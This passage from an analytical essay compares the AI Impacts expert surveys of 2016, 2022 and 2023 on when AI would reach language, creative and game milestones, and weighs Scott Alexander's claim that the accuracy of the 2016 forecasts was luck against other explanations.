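AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on both. The researchers returned to asking about feasibility and kept all 32 of the old tasks, including any they thought AI had already done. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, and each task received about 250 estimates, so a few odd answers affect its results much less.

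The next table compares the median years in which respondents expected an even chance of each milestone, as Alexander listed them, with the wait in brackets. The last column shows how far the answers to that question fell between 2022 and 2023, based on tests in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey. These are falls in averages that leave out the most extreme answers, so they can't simply be subtracted from the medians.

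| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Fall by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2021 (5 years) | 2026.5 (4.5 years) | 1.6 years |
| Transcription | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) | 2.7 |
| Translation | 2023 (7) | 2027 (5) | 2.7 |
| Telephone banking | 2022 (6) | 2027 (5) | 1.2 |
| Reading aloud | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) | 1.9 |
| History essay | 2023 (7) | 2025 (3) | 1.2 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) | 2.3 |
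| Translation from subtitles | 2026 (10) | 2028 (6) | 2.7 |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 (10) | 2032 (10) | 5.0 |
| Song in an artist's style | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) | 2.4 |
| Top-40 song | 2026 (10) | 2029 (7) | 2.6 |
| Translation from one bilingual document | 2036 (20) | 2032 (10) | 2.5 |
| Bestseller | 2046 (30) | 2032 (10) | 6.1 |

The most common median forecast was a wait of ten years in 2016 and five years in 2022. Respondents in 2022 expected shorter waits for 12 of the 13 milestones, but only two of the forecast dates moved earlier, because the waits were counted from six years later.

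In the 2023 survey, all 13 forecast times were shorter. The forecast for writing a bestseller fell the most of all 32 tasks. The forecast for the essay fell by little more than the gap between the two surveys, and that change was not statistically significant.

When Grace and colleagues combined both framings, 21 of the 32 tasks had earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022 and 11 had later ones. The average task forecast moved one year earlier, while researchers' forecast for machines that outperform people at everything moved 13 years earlier. Researchers' views of the distant future therefore changed far more than their views of specific tasks during a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4.

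Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave every language and creative milestone, including writing a bestseller, at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. Grace and colleagues report that the forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of producing a song in a particular artist's style by 2028.

The journal article also reports that, compared with the 2016 forecasts, the new dates were earlier for three of "18 tasks asked in 2016" and later for the other 15. The three were the bestseller and two mathematics tasks, proving publishable theorems and winning the Putnam student competition. The 2016 survey asked about 32 tasks, so the comparison evidently covers only some of them, perhaps the 18 that the 2019 survey reused. If so, researchers in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's public release, gave later dates for translation, transcription and the essay than researchers had given in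 2016.

Transcription, translation and the history essay are the three milestones that systems have met even on the strict readings, so they are the fairest test of the later forecasts. Under the one-year rule, all three were feasible by April 2024, and the essay by March 2022, before the 2022 survey opened. The 2022 medians were at least three years too late on each. The 2016 medians were closer on all three, although those respondents were forecasting six years earlier.

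### Alexander's argument that 2016 was luck

Alexander found the accuracy of the 2016 medians "mind-boggling" when he first compared them with events, but the 2022 results changed his mind. By his count, AI had met nine of the 32 milestones by mid-2023, all of them earlier than the 2022 medians. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then.

Three of the nine milestones had happened before the 2022 survey began. The clearest case is poker, which respondents expected in 2027 even though Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top professionals in July 2019. The other two were grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple Python code. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT met five more when it came out nearly four months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

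Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. They say about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a medium one and 50 for a hard one. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. If people always say "six years" and the task is done in 2023, those who said it in 2016 are off by one year and those who said it in 2022 are off by five, though neither group had any insight into the date.

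Part of his evidence is weaker than it seems. He stresses that nine milestones came early and none came late, but he was writing in 2023 and no median date in the 2022 survey was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

The 10% dates are a better test. If those forecasts were good, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before their 10% dates, but by his count eight already had. He could have made a stronger case, because his 2022 list leaves out two milestones that his 2016 list counts as met, one of them transcription. But five of the eight or nine milestones met came from one chatbot, so those five count more like one surprise than five separate ones.

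Alexander's own figures also count against the strictest version of the theory, in which respondents always give the same waits. Every date would then have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas none would have moved if respondents had settled views and learned nothing new. Alexander found a median slip of three years across all the milestones. The median for the 13 language and creative ones was only two years, so researchers did react to progress in language, though not nearly enough.

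The few people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 don't seem to have had settled views. Nine of them estimated both times how long it would take for the translation milestone to have a 50% chance of being met, and their median answer rose from five years to ten. Among the four who did the same for the essay, the median rose from seven years to 25. The tougher wording must explain some of this, and four people are very few, but their median more than tripled while the technology was improving, which doesn't look like the result of careful modeling.

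### Other explanations

Respondents to the 2022 survey were just as wrong about the five ChatGPT milestones, which AI hadn't met when the survey closed, as they were about milestones it had already met. Alexander used the five as a control group to check whether the questions about milestones already met had misled respondents. Someone who is asked how many years AI will take to win at poker, for example, may assume that the question means something harder than what Pluribus did.

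That control is weaker than he thought, because three of the five milestones are the question-answering ones. WebGPT had already met one of them in December 2021 on the loose reading, but nobody has yet met any of the three on the strict readings.

Respondents to the 2019 survey gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at every Atari game by 2024. Five or six months after the survey, DeepMind announced a program that Zhang and colleagues count as having done so. Nobody had reached the milestone when respondents answered, but their forecast was still years too late.

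The form of the question could also be to blame. Asking "how many years" encourages people to give a positive number, and Alexander notes that only a few people answered zero for tasks that AI had already done. But respondents in the fixed-years framing avoided this problem because they gave a probability instead, and in 2019 their median estimate of the chance of success at Atari within one year was still only 10%. The form of the question may have made the poker answers worse, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

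Strict reading is a good explanation for the question-answering milestones. Building a machine that beats an expert on *any* easily googled question is very hard, and a respondent who took "any" literally was right to put it years away. Strict reading doesn't explain the forecast for poker, or those for transcription, translation and the essay, where the 2022 medians were too late even on the strict readings. And if the 2016 respondents read the factoid question just as strictly, their median date of 2021 was far too early, and it looked good only because Levermore and Alexander judged it generously.

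The remaining explanation, unfamiliarity, is probably the main reason for the poker answers. The survey assigned its tasks at random, and someone who works on medical images might never have heard of Pluribus. The news evidently spread slowly, since the answers for poker fell by only about a year between 2022 and 2023. But this explanation supports Alexander more than it challenges him, because respondents in 2016 were just as likely to get tasks outside their field, so many of their answers must have been guesses too.

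Grace and colleagues are cautious about their respondents' accuracy. They point out that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that small changes in wording produce large changes in the answers. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, which is the best defence of the 2016 results. But averaging helps only if the errors are in different directions, and in 2022 most were in the same direction.

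Alexander is probably right that luck helped in 2016, but the forecasts were less successful than he believed. As their Brier score showed, the respondents got the overall pace about right but were poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. The 2022 respondents were also poor at this. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI met the milestones. Many people in 2016 answered "ten years", and language models happened to arrive within that time. If the models had come five years later, the same answers would have looked too optimistic.
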